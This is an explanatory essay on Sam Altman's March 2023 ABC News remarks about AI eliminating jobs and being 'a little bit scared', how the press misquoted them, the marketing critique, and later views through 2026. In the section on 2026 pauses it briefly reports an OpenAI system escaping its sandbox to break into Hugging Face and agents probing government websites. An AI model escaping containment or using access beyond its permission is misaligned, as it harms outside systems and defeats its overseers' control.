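# Sam Altman's 2023 ABC News interview on AI and jobs

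## What Altman said to ABC News in March 2023

On 15 March 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, gave an interview to Rebecca Jarvis, chief business, technology and economics correspondent of the American broadcaster ABC News. OpenAI had released its AI model GPT-4 the day before. Altman told Jarvis that AI would eliminate many current jobs, but added that "We can make much better ones." He also said people should be happy that OpenAI was "a little bit scared" of its technology. Within three days Fox News in the United States and NDTV in India had repeated both remarks. Both outlets joined the remark on jobs to a sentence that, in the longest version of the interview that ABC published, answers a different question.

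Altman was 37 at the time. He had been president of Y Combinator, which backs early-stage startups, from 2014 to 2019. According to the biography in Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024), he co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit lab that aimed to build general-purpose AI for everyone's benefit. He still led the company in September 2026, when he gave the interview that Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) is based on.

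Most people knew OpenAI through ChatGPT, a chatbot released in November 2022. ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within a few months, while TikTok took nine months and Instagram nearly three years. *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023), published in Fortune on Tuesday 14 March, reported the release that day of GPT-4, the newest of the language models behind the chatbot. These models learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. According to OpenAI figures reported by ABC's Good Morning America, GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile on the US bar exam, while its predecessor scored in the 10th. Altman called the model "still flawed, still limited" in a tweet about the release.

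### Dates and versions

ABC's photographs of the two in conversation are dated 15 March, and one of the speakers mentions a feature OpenAI had shown "yesterday in the GPT-4 launch". ABC published its written story, Good Morning America's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023), on Thursday 16 March and told readers to watch that evening's news broadcast for the interview. A copy bylined to its three reporters, Ordonez, Dunn and Noll (2023), is time-stamped the next morning.

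At least three Good Morning America videos followed on 17 March. *OpenAI CEO, CTO on risks and how AI will reshape society* (2023), called the extended version from here on, is the longest at 21 minutes and 21 seconds. *Inside the mind behind ChatGPT* (2023) lasts eight and a half minutes, and the short version, *OpenAI CEO says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023), lasts four minutes and 36 seconds. Even the extended version is edited, since the written story quotes sentences of Altman's that are missing from the video.

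The fullest text of the extended version is a machine-made transcript that Brigham Young University (BYU) hosts online. It has timings but no speaker labels, so it doesn't show whether the person answering is Altman or Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, whom Jarvis also interviewed. There is little doubt that Altman made the remarks on jobs, because ABC's reporters credited him with the main lines of the first answer and Jarvis addressed the question before the second answer to "Sam".

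### The two exchanges on jobs

Jobs first came up almost eleven minutes into the extended version. Altman had just said that OpenAI's models were better understood as reasoning engines than as stores of facts. Jarvis replied that such capabilities "could wipe out millions of jobs" and asked why anyone would need a human if a machine could reason.

"A lot of stuff," Altman answered. He said OpenAI was trying to make its products a tool for people, an "amplifier of humans". People who hear about ChatGPT tend to be dubious, he said, then a little afraid, and then they use it and find that it helps them do their jobs better. He added that every great technological revolution had changed jobs and eliminated some, and that he was "sure we'll see a lot of that here". He had therefore conceded displacement, the loss of jobs to machines, about three minutes before the sentence that made the headlines.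 He offered the reassurance that people find new work because human creativity and the demand for new things have no limit, but he admitted that he did not know what the new jobs would be.

Altman then said he worried most that some of these shifts could happen in a "single digit number of years", which from March 2023 means by early 2032 at the latest. In the extended version, this sentence begins with "But", though nothing before it sets up a contrast. Ordonez and colleagues include what seems to be the missing first half, in which Altman said that humanity had shown "over a couple of generations" that it adapts wonderfully to major technological shifts.

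When that half is included, Altman's worry weakens his reassurance. He expected new work to appear because it had in the past, but the changes he had in mind took generations. If this change happens within a decade, the precedent is a much weaker guide to how people will cope, which he seems to have recognized. He did not estimate how likely such a fast change was.

Jarvis returned to the subject about three and a half minutes later with a longer and more hostile question. "You've said AI will likely eliminate millions of jobs," she began. She then raised racial bias, misinformation, machines smarter than all of humanity combined and consequences too terrible to imagine, and asked why on earth he had created the technology. Altman replied that AI could also do the opposite of all those things. AI "is going to eliminate a lot of current jobs, that's true", he said, and immediately added, "We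 can make much better ones." He closed by saying it was important to talk about the downsides and try to avoid them while pushing towards the upsides.

The two halves of the remark differ in strength. The first is a flat prediction. It has no "may" or "could" in it, though it also has no number beyond "a lot" and no date. The second half is about what is possible. "We can make" better jobs leaves room for nobody making them, so a paraphrase in which Altman said that AI "will create better ones" overstates him. (He did go further that June, when he told an audience in India that "there will be new, better jobs", as Fortune (2023) reported.)

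The "we" in those six words might mean OpenAI, the AI industry or people in general, though Altman's earlier answer that "we find new jobs" suggests people in general. He did not say whether "better" meant better paid, more interesting or more secure. The closest he came to giving a standard was in a later answer about AI as a whole, where he said one sign of having got it right would be that most people think they are much better off than before. He also did not claim that there would be as many new jobs as lost ones, or that the people who lost the old jobs would get the new ones. The remark therefore contains no forecast of the net employment effect, meaning the jobs AI creates minus the jobs lost because of it.

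One phrase remains in dispute. Just before the prediction about jobs, Altman said "if it's properly done", and the machine that produced the transcript attached those words to what follows:

- On the transcript's punctuation, AI will eliminate a lot of current jobs if it is properly done. Job losses would then be a result of success.
- With the full stop a few words later, AI can do the opposite of all those bad things if it is properly done. The job losses then come whether or not anyone does it properly.

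The second reading fits the conversation better. "That's true" sounds like Altman granting a point that Jarvis has just made, and it would be odd to grant it only on condition that things go well. Fox News, NDTV and the conservative site The Blaze all started their quotation after the disputed phrase, which fits either reading. Video Highlight's *OpenAI CEO, CTO on risks and how AI will reshape society*, an automatic summary of the extended version, has the first reading, but it is poor evidence because it probably inherited its punctuation from a machine transcript. The question is unsettled, but it affects only the condition, since on both readings Altman expected many current jobs to go.

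### "A little bit scared" and the button

The remark about fear came less than a minute and a half into the extended version, before jobs came up. Altman had said that society's creative power kept surprising OpenAI. Jarvis responded to the word "surprise" by saying it was exhilarating but also terrifying, because a huge number of unknowns could turn out very badly for society. She asked what he thought about that.

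Altman answered that OpenAI had to be cautious, but that developing everything in a lab would not work. The company had to release products to the public so that it could make its mistakes "while the stakes are low". He added that people should be happy that "we're a little bit scared" of the technology. When Jarvis asked whether that included him, he said it did, and that if he said otherwise, people should "either not trust me or be very unhappy I'm in this job". Critics have since read the remark about being scared as marketing, though in the interview Altman offered it as a reason to trust the company.

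The next exchange makes it fairly clear what Altman was scared of. When Jarvis asked for the worst possible outcome, he named large-scale disinformation and offensive cyberattacks, the latter because the models were getting better at writing computer code. He expressed his worry about jobs more than nine minutes later, in answer to a different question.

The answer about slowing down came directly after the jobs remark. BYU's transcript runs three questions about a button together without speaker labels, so the reader has to infer who asked each one. Altman seems to ask the first two, which are whether Jarvis would push a button to stop the technology if that meant giving up a cure for all diseases, or an excellent education for every child. Jarvis seems to respond with the third, which is whether he would push it if there were a 5 percent chance that the technology would end the world.

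Asked about stopping, Altman said, "I would push a button to slow it down," and added that he thought people would need to find ways to slow the technology over time. He did not say that he would stop, who should slow the technology, or what would trigger a slowdown.

The answer is in slight tension with his case for releasing products early. Altman argued that building a "GPT-7" in secret and releasing it all at once would do more harm, because people need time to react and to learn where the dangers are. He said that OpenAI had finished GPT-4 about seven months before the interview and had since been consulting safety experts and having the system tested. Releasing models in stages makes each step smaller but does not by itself slow the overall pace, which he had said was his biggest worry about jobs.

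### How the reporting changed the remarks

Ordonez and colleagues omitted Altman's sentences about eliminating jobs and about better jobs from ABC's written story. Under the heading "Will AI replace jobs?", they wrote instead that Altman thought AI would likely replace "some jobs in the near future". That is weaker than "a lot of current jobs", and it adds a rough date that his remark lacks. They kept the worry about speed, in its fuller form.

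Fox News used the sentence as its headline. In *Tech guru behind ChatGPT 'a little bit scared' of his creation*, Clark (2023) printed the remark and continued without a break inside the same quotation marks: "We can make much better ones. The reason to develop AI at all". The quotation ends with Altman calling AI the greatest technology humanity has yet developed. NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Worried That ChatGPT May 'Eliminate Lot Of Current Jobs'* (2023) has the same joined quotation, but its headline has "may" instead of "is going to".

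In the extended version, the two statements are seven minutes apart. The line about the greatest technology answers an earlier question about why OpenAI had released AI into the world before the guardrails were in place. Altman first asked Jarvis, "You mean like why develop AI at all?" A reply beginning "the reason to develop AI at all" would fit that question exactly. Those words are missing from the extended version, but The Blaze's *CEO behind ChatGPT admits he's 'a little bit scared'* quotes the full sentence and keeps it separate from the jobs remark, so they probably come from another of ABC's edits. It is unclear whether ABC's editors joined the two statements, perhaps in the short version, or Fox's writer did. Either way, the joined quotation turns an answer about why to build AI into a justification for the job losses.

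Clark's article also changed the reason for Altman's fear. In it, Altman was pressed on why he was scared, gave the answer about trust, and then "continued" with the elimination of jobs, as if that were the cause. NDTV's article has the same sequence. In the extended version, the two remarks are about thirteen minutes apart.

Jarvis introduced the figure of "millions" in her first question on jobs and attributed it to Altman in her second. He did not dispute the attribution, but he gave no number himself in the extended version. The Blaze nonetheless reported that he had "admitted" that AI systems would likely wipe out millions of jobs. The same article included his statement that society can adapt wonderfully to technological shifts but omitted the warning about speed that followed.

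Altman's line about being scared was also misreported. The Washington Examiner's *Good for public to be 'little scared' of ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO says* turned it into a remark that he was happy to see the public scared, and misdated the interview to a Sunday. ABC's own follow-up segment, Good Morning America's *After Chat GPT CEO says he's 'a little scared' of AI* (2023), slightly alters the phrase in its headline but keeps it in quotation marks. By June, Shin's *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed* (2023) reported that he had said it to senators at a committee hearing. The jobs remark is easy to confuse with one from May 2024, when Altman again said that AI was "going to eliminate a lot of current jobs", in a conversation reported by MIT Sloan, and added that whole classes of jobs would disappear.

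## Was "a little bit scared" candour or marketing?

Altman's own defence combines two points he made in the interview, that nobody should trust a developer who feels no fear and that early release limits the harm from mistakes. On this view, a company can reasonably fear a product and still sell it, because releasing it is part of making it safe.

The argument about trust gives people a reason to distrust a developer who has no fear, but a developer who is afraid may still be reckless. The argument is also easy to make, so an executive who was only pretending to worry would have given Jarvis much the same answer.

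### Merchant's argument

The technology columnist Brian Merchant argued that Altman's talk of fear was marketing in *Afraid of AI?*, published in the Los Angeles Times on 31 March 2023. He asked why an executive would repeatedly say in public that his own product worried him, and answered that OpenAI was selling power. A frightening reputation would ruin most products, but warning that a tool is dangerously powerful also advertises the tool and makes people want to try it.

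Merchant thought the larger benefit lay in sales to companies. He considered $20-a-month subscriptions an unproven business and expected OpenAI to depend on corporate customers and partnerships like its $10 billion deal with Microsoft. Corporate buyers fear that competitors will automate before they do. Merchant took this point from the historian David Noble, who studied factory automation in the 1970s and 1980s and concluded that managers' fear of missing out largely drove it. If managers believe an upheaval is coming, they will buy the product whether or not it is much use to them.

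People would not have believed such warnings from an ordinary software company, but OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit that described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It added a profit-making arm with capped returns in 2019, but according to Merchant, journalists and scientists were used to treating it as a research institution and so took its alarming claims as findings, including those in a paper it had co-written on how many jobs language models might affect.

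Merchant also argued that a company really worried about an "ultra-powerful" tool would not attach it to a search engine that billions of people can use. Microsoft's Bing was already running on OpenAI's technology. He objected that making mistakes while the stakes are low requires the public to let OpenAI judge the stakes, at a time when the company was trying to reach $1 billion in revenue the following year.

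Merchant also cited the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Meredith Whittaker, who argued that fear of an all-powerful machine distracts from the harm AI already does. Gebru said one of the biggest harms of language models is the claim that they have "human-competitive intelligence". Merchant's own list of neglected problems included biased results, misinformation, the use of artists' work, and lower pay for copywriters and coders who still have work.

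This complaint fits the mood of that month better than it fits Altman's remark. Disinformation, one of the two dangers Altman named to Jarvis, resembles an item on Merchant's list.

### Replies to the marketing charge

In *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?*, Justin Hendrix (2023) asked Merchant whether OpenAI wasn't doing what people wanted technology firms to do. Hendrix, who edits the nonprofit publication Tech Policy Press, broadly shared Merchant's doubts. But he pointed out that OpenAI had perhaps been more open about the possible downsides of its technology than any other startup, and had published papers on disinformation and on the effects on labour. Social media executives had taken about two decades and many subpoenas to do anything similar.

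Merchant agreed that OpenAI deserved some credit, but he asked why the warnings had become most apocalyptic, and the technology most secret, just when the company stood to make the most money. He did not know whether the strategy was fully conscious, and he had "no doubt" that many founders and experts in the field were true believers. But he maintained that OpenAI must by then have noticed that each dire statement brought another round of news coverage.

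That leaves a weaker charge than the column's headline suggests. Someone can sincerely believe a warning and also be good at publicity, so "candour or marketing" is partly a false choice. Merchant mostly explains why OpenAI would profit from Altman's fear, which would be true even if the fear were sincere. Similarly, a company that sells flood insurance gains when people worry about floods, whether or not a flood is likely or the company's director expects one.

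His account of why companies buy automation also fits a different sentence from the interview, Altman's statement that AI "is going to eliminate a lot of current jobs". If anything Altman told ABC worked as a sales pitch to employers, it was probably that remark, because it implies that the product can do the work of paid staff. A manager who wants to cut labour costs learns nothing useful from hearing that Altman is afraid of disinformation.

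Altman voiced fear of AI before he had an AI product to sell. In February 2015, some ten months before OpenAI's launch, he wrote on his personal blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". This is fairly good evidence that he did not invent the worry to promote ChatGPT, though it is weaker evidence of what he felt in 2023. By that November he was saying that he did not think everyone would go extinct and that "it's going to be great". If the fear had been mainly a sales technique, it should not have faded as sales grew. His change of tone could mean that he had become less worried, or that he was adjusting his message to please investors and regulators.

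Some researchers with no product to sell share the fear. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI who stayed out of the big technology companies, has become one of the most prominent people to warn that AI could cause human extinction. His warnings make it hard to dismiss the danger as a marketing invention, but his sincerity is little evidence of Altman's. Gebru, who also had no chatbot to sell, thought the talk of powerful machines was itself harmful.

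Several of the biggest sellers of AI have also promoted it without appealing to fear. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI, although Microsoft had put OpenAI's technology into a search engine. In September 2026 the head of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, was arguing against any slowdown. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes his advice to "run as fast as you can". He is hardly neutral, since Nvidia would lose orders if its customers slowed down. But if fear were the best way to sell AI, one would expect these two companies to use it too.

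### The pauses of 2026

BBC Future raised the charge again in April 2026 in *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, a title that nearly repeats the headline of Merchant's column. The article appeared before OpenAI's own models gave people better reasons to be afraid that summer.

In July news broke that an OpenAI system had escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment where the company was testing it, and had broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman called this OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call. In 2023 Merchant had told Hendrix that he was "intensely skeptical" that the technology was as powerful as OpenAI claimed. He expected software ten years later to be a variation on what already existed, "confined by the guardrails that we give it". A model got past its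 guardrails little more than three years after he said this. Merchant was wrong about the technology, and the cyberattacks that Altman had said he feared were a real danger, but Merchant could still have been right about why Altman talked about that danger.

OpenAI's next actions bear more directly on motive, because Merchant had argued that a company with real fears would hold back. In August OpenAI announced that it had slowed down. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its test environments and monitoring, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of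 safety and alignment", alignment being the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

A pause delays products and gives competitors time, so it is harder to fake than a remark on television. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had just said it would not need to pause its own most capable models if it followed its stated safeguards, so OpenAI was slowing down without any assurance that Anthropic would do the same. But both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company whose model has just hacked a third party has a strong reason to show investors that it is in control.

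The second pause came a month later. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, it ran from 20 September to 1 October 2026 and covered both training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. The trigger was a research model that had gained limited internet access. The Associated Press story *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, published by KQED, instead dates the decision to Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer.

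These five days matter for judging OpenAI's motive. If it stopped training on the 20th, before telling the public, publicity seems a less likely motive, but if it decided on the 25th, the pause looks more like a response to bad news. OpenAI knows best when its training stopped, but it also benefits from the earlier date. The company announced on 23 October that it had resumed training with tighter security and no internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

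The pauses are the best evidence that OpenAI's leaders take the danger seriously enough to give something up for safety. They also lend some support to Altman's 2023 statement that he would push a button to slow the technology down. But they were short, they followed accidents, and they came more than three years after the interview. In March 2023 OpenAI was expanding access to its models as fast as it could, and Merchant's objection about the search engine still applies to that period. Altman's best reply is that OpenAI had to release something in order to learn, but that does not explain why the release had to be so large.

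### Slowing down and accepting "bad things"

Altman's words in the autumn of 2026 are weaker evidence than the pauses. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for oversight and slower development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman agreed within hours. By that evening the four biggest AI labs had endorsed slowing down, even if it meant somewhat slower growth, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

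A company risks little by endorsing a slowdown that nobody enforces, and OpenAI could keep its place near the front if a slowdown bound every company equally. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, made this point more harshly about the legislation Amodei proposed in November. He called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large firms can afford and startups can't. His criticism has the same gap as Merchant's argument, since a rule can suit the big labs and still be needed. Still, VandeHei and Allen found that eleven weeks after Amodei's first call there were no new laws, only a voluntary accord that the labs had signed at the White House.

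In October Altman seemed to say the opposite. Asked on a Politico podcast how OpenAI's view of regulation differed from Anthropic's, he replied that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it. In the rest of his answer, reported in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he said he would not severely restrict access to guarantee that there were no scams, misuse or major hacks, because he expected people to do far more good than harm. He would accept "bounded risks", which he described as risks that developers understand, but not catastrophic ones.

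So he did not contradict his support for a slowdown, which was about catastrophic harm. He was also fairly consistent with 2023, because releasing a product in order to learn from mistakes already means accepting some harm. But in 2023 he counted cyberattacks among the worst outcomes, and by October 2026 he was listing "major hacks" among the things the world should put up with. He may have come to fear something worse. Strict limits on access would also lose OpenAI customers.

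This is also a problem for the marketing theory. If Altman's fear in 2023 and his tolerance of "bad things" in 2026 were both sales pitches (critics say the same of his recent reassurance about jobs), then the theory can explain almost anything he says, and only his conduct could count against it.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The essay proposed limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people. Labs would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The essay also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

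Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, said this belonged in a satirical newspaper and wished there were "someone who could do something about it". The joke is a little unfair, because OpenAI had paused training twice in the previous few months. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, makes the better criticism that the proposal amounts to having no limits at all. That is too strong if labs must prove their safeguards before continuing. But Altman wrote in an accompanying post that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows, so how far they would restrain OpenAI depends on who judges that confidence.

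## How Altman's view of jobs changed, and who disagreed

For three years after the ABC interview, Altman kept predicting that AI would eliminate many jobs and that new ones would follow. In May 2026 he said he had been wrong about part of this.

### Tasks, jobs and whole classes of jobs

In June 2023 Altman told an audience in India that existing AI systems were bad at whole jobs but good at tasks. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says A.I. tools are ‘very good at doing tasks’* (Mollman, 2023) reports his example of a computer programmer, who would eventually manage something like a team of very junior developers, each able to do one minute's work at a time. Altman expected the tasks to grow to ten minutes and then an hour. The programmer would still have to decide what to build and how the parts fit together, though Altman added that "maybe it eventually learns that, too".

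This explained how AI could have the effect Altman had described to ABC. If AI takes over tasks, a job disappears only when too little of it is left to be worth paying someone for. Altman also thought many jobs would survive, because the world wanted far more software than it had. He said that making every developer three times as efficient would not come close to meeting the demand. But he warned that a very fast change would require a new "socioeconomic contract". He had already suggested universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, as a cushion.

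He sounded harsher in The Atlantic that July. He rejected the idea that AI would only supplement workers and said that jobs would definitely go away, according to Tech.co's *ChatGPT Creator Sam Altman Says AI Will Take People’s Jobs* (2023). This is compatible with his remarks in India, which described the systems of the day. He still expected better jobs to replace the lost ones. Tech.co suggests that "better" might mean higher-paying, but that looks like the writer's guess.

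At MIT in May 2024, Altman repeated almost word for word the prediction he had made to Jarvis on ABC. Eastwood, in *Sam Altman believes AI will change the world (and everything else)*, quotes him adding that there would be "classes of jobs that totally go away". This addition made the claim stronger, because someone who loses a job can often find the same kind of work with another employer, but not if the whole class of job has gone. In the same answer Altman promised "entirely new jobs", but he did not call them better.

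At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, Altman said that entire categories of job would be "totally, totally gone", and gave customer support as an example (Schneid, 2026, *Sam Altman Says AI 'Jobs Apocalypse' He Once Predicted Probably Won't Happen*). A month later, he told the podcaster Cleo Abram that he worried less about a 22-year-old than about a 62-year-old who does not want to retrain (Fortune, 2025). He now seemed to accept that some older workers would not get the new jobs, which went beyond what he had said in the ABC interview.

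In December 2025 Altman told the television host Jimmy Fallon that he worried about "the rate of change", the same worry he had expressed to Jarvis. Fore (2025), in *Even the man behind ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, is worried*, also quotes him as having "no doubt" that people would find new jobs and hoping they would be "much better jobs". In India he had promised better jobs, so hoping for them was a small retreat, roughly to what he told ABC, that people "can" make them.

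### "Delighted to be wrong"

In February 2026, Altman still expected AI's real effect on jobs to become "palpable" within the next few years (Fortune, 2026). His emphasis changed that spring, when he wrote on X that OpenAI wanted to "augment and elevate" people and called "jobs doomerism" "likely long-term wrong" (Neowin, *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*).

Altman explained his new view most fully on 26 May, when he spoke by video link to a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. Matt Comyn, the bank's chief executive, interviewed him. CommBank's *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026) reports that Altman thought OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and he was "delighted to be wrong about this".

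Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters report, notes that Altman gave no job figures. He defended having raised the alarm because he had seen "a real risk", and added that "it still may", apparently meaning that the job losses might still come. But he did not expect the "jobs apocalypse" that some other AI companies talked about.

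Altman explained that people want to deal with people. He had tried letting an AI answer his email and his messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, with replies labelled as coming from "Sam's AI". Morrissey's *'Surprisingly dehumanising'* takes its title from his reaction. He went back to answering some messages himself, and said he could not imagine handing this work to an AI "anytime soon", although it took up a huge amount of his time. The experience had "updated" him towards thinking that AI would not replace the human contact that many jobs involve.

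This is weak evidence for a claim about the labour market. People who write to the head of OpenAI usually want an answer from him personally, whereas someone disputing a phone bill may only want the bill corrected. Much entry-level office work is drafting and checking documents that customers never see. The argument also fits badly with Altman's example from the previous July, when he expected AI to take over customer support, which consists almost entirely of dealing with people.

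Altman had already said at MIT that "humans are wired to care about other humans", in the same conversation in which he predicted that whole classes of jobs would disappear. So that idea can't fully explain why he changed his mind two years later.

Altman gave a simpler explanation for the missing job losses in the same interview. He said that businesses' adoption of AI was "still very early", and that it would be "psychologically convenient" to pretend the changes were a long way off. If companies have barely begun to use AI, the small number of jobs lost so far is weak evidence of how many will be lost later. Comyn was also less reassuring than Altman, his guest. HCAMag's *CBA chief Matt Comyn warns against 'false reassurance' on AI job losses* quotes an article in which he wrote that it would not be fair to pretend "every role can be preserved". His bank was among the companies that had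 announced they were replacing some jobs with AI.

### Did he retract the 2023 remark?

Altman mostly retracted the timing. In Sydney he withdrew the expectation of heavy entry-level losses "by now", but he did not say that current jobs were safe. His prediction to ABC had no date, so the state of the job market in May 2026 could not refute it. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, contrasts the retraction with warnings Altman gave about entry-level work in June 2025. But the remark she quotes from that month, made on his brother's podcast, does not mention entry-level jobs. He said that "a lot of jobs will go away" and that people are good at finding new things to do, the same two points he had made to ABC.

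Altman's explanation implies that AI could eventually take fewer jobs, as well as taking them later. If customers will always insist on a person for some work, AI will never take those jobs, however good it becomes. Altman did not say how much this would lower the total, and "a lot of current jobs" is vague enough that it could still be true if the total were considerably lower.

Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot* also describes his position as having evolved more than reversed. The larger change came before the ABC interview. In 2014 Altman had warned of "a new idle class", and in 2021 he wrote that the price of many kinds of labour would "fall toward zero". By 2024 he was writing that he had "no fear that we'll run out of things to do", though he allowed that these might not look like "real jobs" to people today.

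In July 2026 he wrote on X that he was "pretty sure" AI had created more jobs than it had eliminated so far, and added, "This is not what I expected." The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman is now "pretty sure" AI is net job-creating* quotes both phrases. He had not given Jarvis a view on AI's net effect on employment, and his new claim covers only the past. Shortly after the Sydney conference, he had told CNBC that the companies he knew that had adopted AI the most were also hiring the most. That is weak support for his claim, because a fast-growing company is likely to do both, whatever AI is doing to jobs elsewhere.

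A Chinese news brief, DoNews' *奥尔特曼称AI迄今创造新就业机会* (2026), dates the post to 12 July. According to the brief, Altman also accused some companies of AI washing (blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes) and said that real displacement would grow over the next few years. An AI model wrote the brief, and both points closely resemble what he had said in February, so the brief may have merged two statements. If he did make these points in July, he was predicting that displacement would threaten the early job gains.

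By October, Altman was again predicting large job losses. In an interview with Stanford's business school, he said that AI would entirely handle "wide swaths" of current jobs, at least as people do them today, but more slowly than many expect. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his 'chronic disappointment' in Gen Z* (Fore, 2026) reports that he advised young workers to start something new. His "chronic disappointment" was that business students always wanted to do what had been "cool five years ago". He thought people with drive and new skills do relatively well "when the ground is shaking the most".

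The advice may well be good for his audience, but it is less useful to someone who wanted a steady first job in an office, the kind he had been discussing in Sydney. OpenAI would also gain from it, since he expected many of the new companies to build on its technology.

### Amodei's case

In May 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He named technology, finance, law and consulting among the fields at risk, and said that companies and governments should stop "sugar-coating" what was coming. Altman's critics often attribute this forecast to the whole industry. Unlike Altman's prediction, it includes numbers and a deadline of May 2030.

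Amodei expects worse than in past technological revolutions because AI substitutes for human thinking in general. Weavers replaced by a machine can still learn other work. But according to saanyaojha's summary of his January 2026 essay, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, he argued that AI enters all the neighbouring kinds of office work at once and can also do the new jobs that would normally appear. Within each field, it also progresses from low-skill to high-skill work. People with weaker cognitive skills in every profession might therefore lose out, and they could form a lasting underclass on very low wages or without work.

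Altman softened this view in May 2026. If AI automates 90 percent of a job, he said, people will do the other 10 percent, which will expand to fill their time and make them about ten times as productive. His argument relies on the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal, because using it had become cheaper. Similarly, cheaper legal work might lead people to buy so much more of it that lawyers stay busy.

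A month later, Amodei warned again in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was "a decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss despite everyone's efforts, and that this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". He said he had issued his warnings so that policymakers and companies could prepare, and that he was not trying to be a "prophet of doom". He proposed wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job, and tax incentives for employers who keep their staff. If demand for labour fell permanently, he would add long-term income support, perhaps through a universal basic income.

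The May and June statements conflict less than they appear to, because the expansion of the last 10 percent protects workers only while AI cannot do that part. Amodei also argued that the pace of AI might overwhelm the usual ways economies adapt, including the Jevons paradox.

Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, was calmer about the near future. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, quotes his view, published in July, that AI had not yet significantly affected the American labour market and would not noticeably raise unemployment within a year. The headline is premature, because Amodei's forecast runs to 2030. But US unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026, so it would have to more than double in under four years to reach even the bottom of Amodei's range.

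Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) describes the two companies as "warring camps". That exaggerates the gap, since Altman expects AI to take over wide swaths of current jobs and Amodei expects it to create some new ones. They disagree about whether new work will keep appearing. Altman has said he doesn't believe people will ever run out of things to do. Amodei agrees up to a point, and notes that people still devote their lives to chess although machines play it better. But he uses this example to argue that life will still have purpose, which doesn't settle whether most people will be able to earn a living. Altman's argument about human contact would counter Amodei's view only if customers will pay enough for that contact to support a large share of the workforce.

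### Why the tone became calmer

In July 2026, the MIT economist David Autor gave the Wall Street Journal two possible reasons why technology leaders had changed their view of AI and jobs (Bindley, 2026, *Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario*). He said they "may have noticed" that the labour market was not changing as rapidly as they expected. They may also have realized that it was "simply bad business" to say that a great new product would destroy the economy.

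A survey that Bindley cites supports the first of these. The consultancy EY-Parthenon found that the share of chief executives who expected AI investment to reduce their headcount significantly fell from about 46 percent in January 2025 to 20 percent in May 2026. Most of them presumably had no AI to sell, so they had less reason than Altman to exaggerate what the technology could do. Experience probably helps explain why they became calmer too.

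But the labour market had not suddenly improved in the spring of 2026. Altman knew that public hostility to AI was growing. In August, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026), he criticized the industry for dwelling on extinction and job losses, which is close to saying that the message was bad for business. Amodei disagrees that AI needs "better marketing" and thinks people are worried because the risks are real.

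Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) also cites the planned share offerings as a possible motive, and quotes podcast host Steve Dowling calling the executives' statements "part fundraising". When Altman spoke in Sydney, OpenAI was weeks from confidentially filing to sell shares, possibly at a valuation of $1 trillion. Noahpinion suggests another motive. Anthropic had recently overtaken OpenAI in revenue, and Altman could present his company as the one that wanted to help workers while its rival replaced them.

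Merchant argued in 2023 that alarm helped to sell AI, and critics have now offered a commercial motive for reassurance too. Both motives could be real, because alarm may appeal to employers but not to voters or to politicians who might regulate the industry. An explanation based on public opinion therefore at least predicts a shift from alarm to reassurance.

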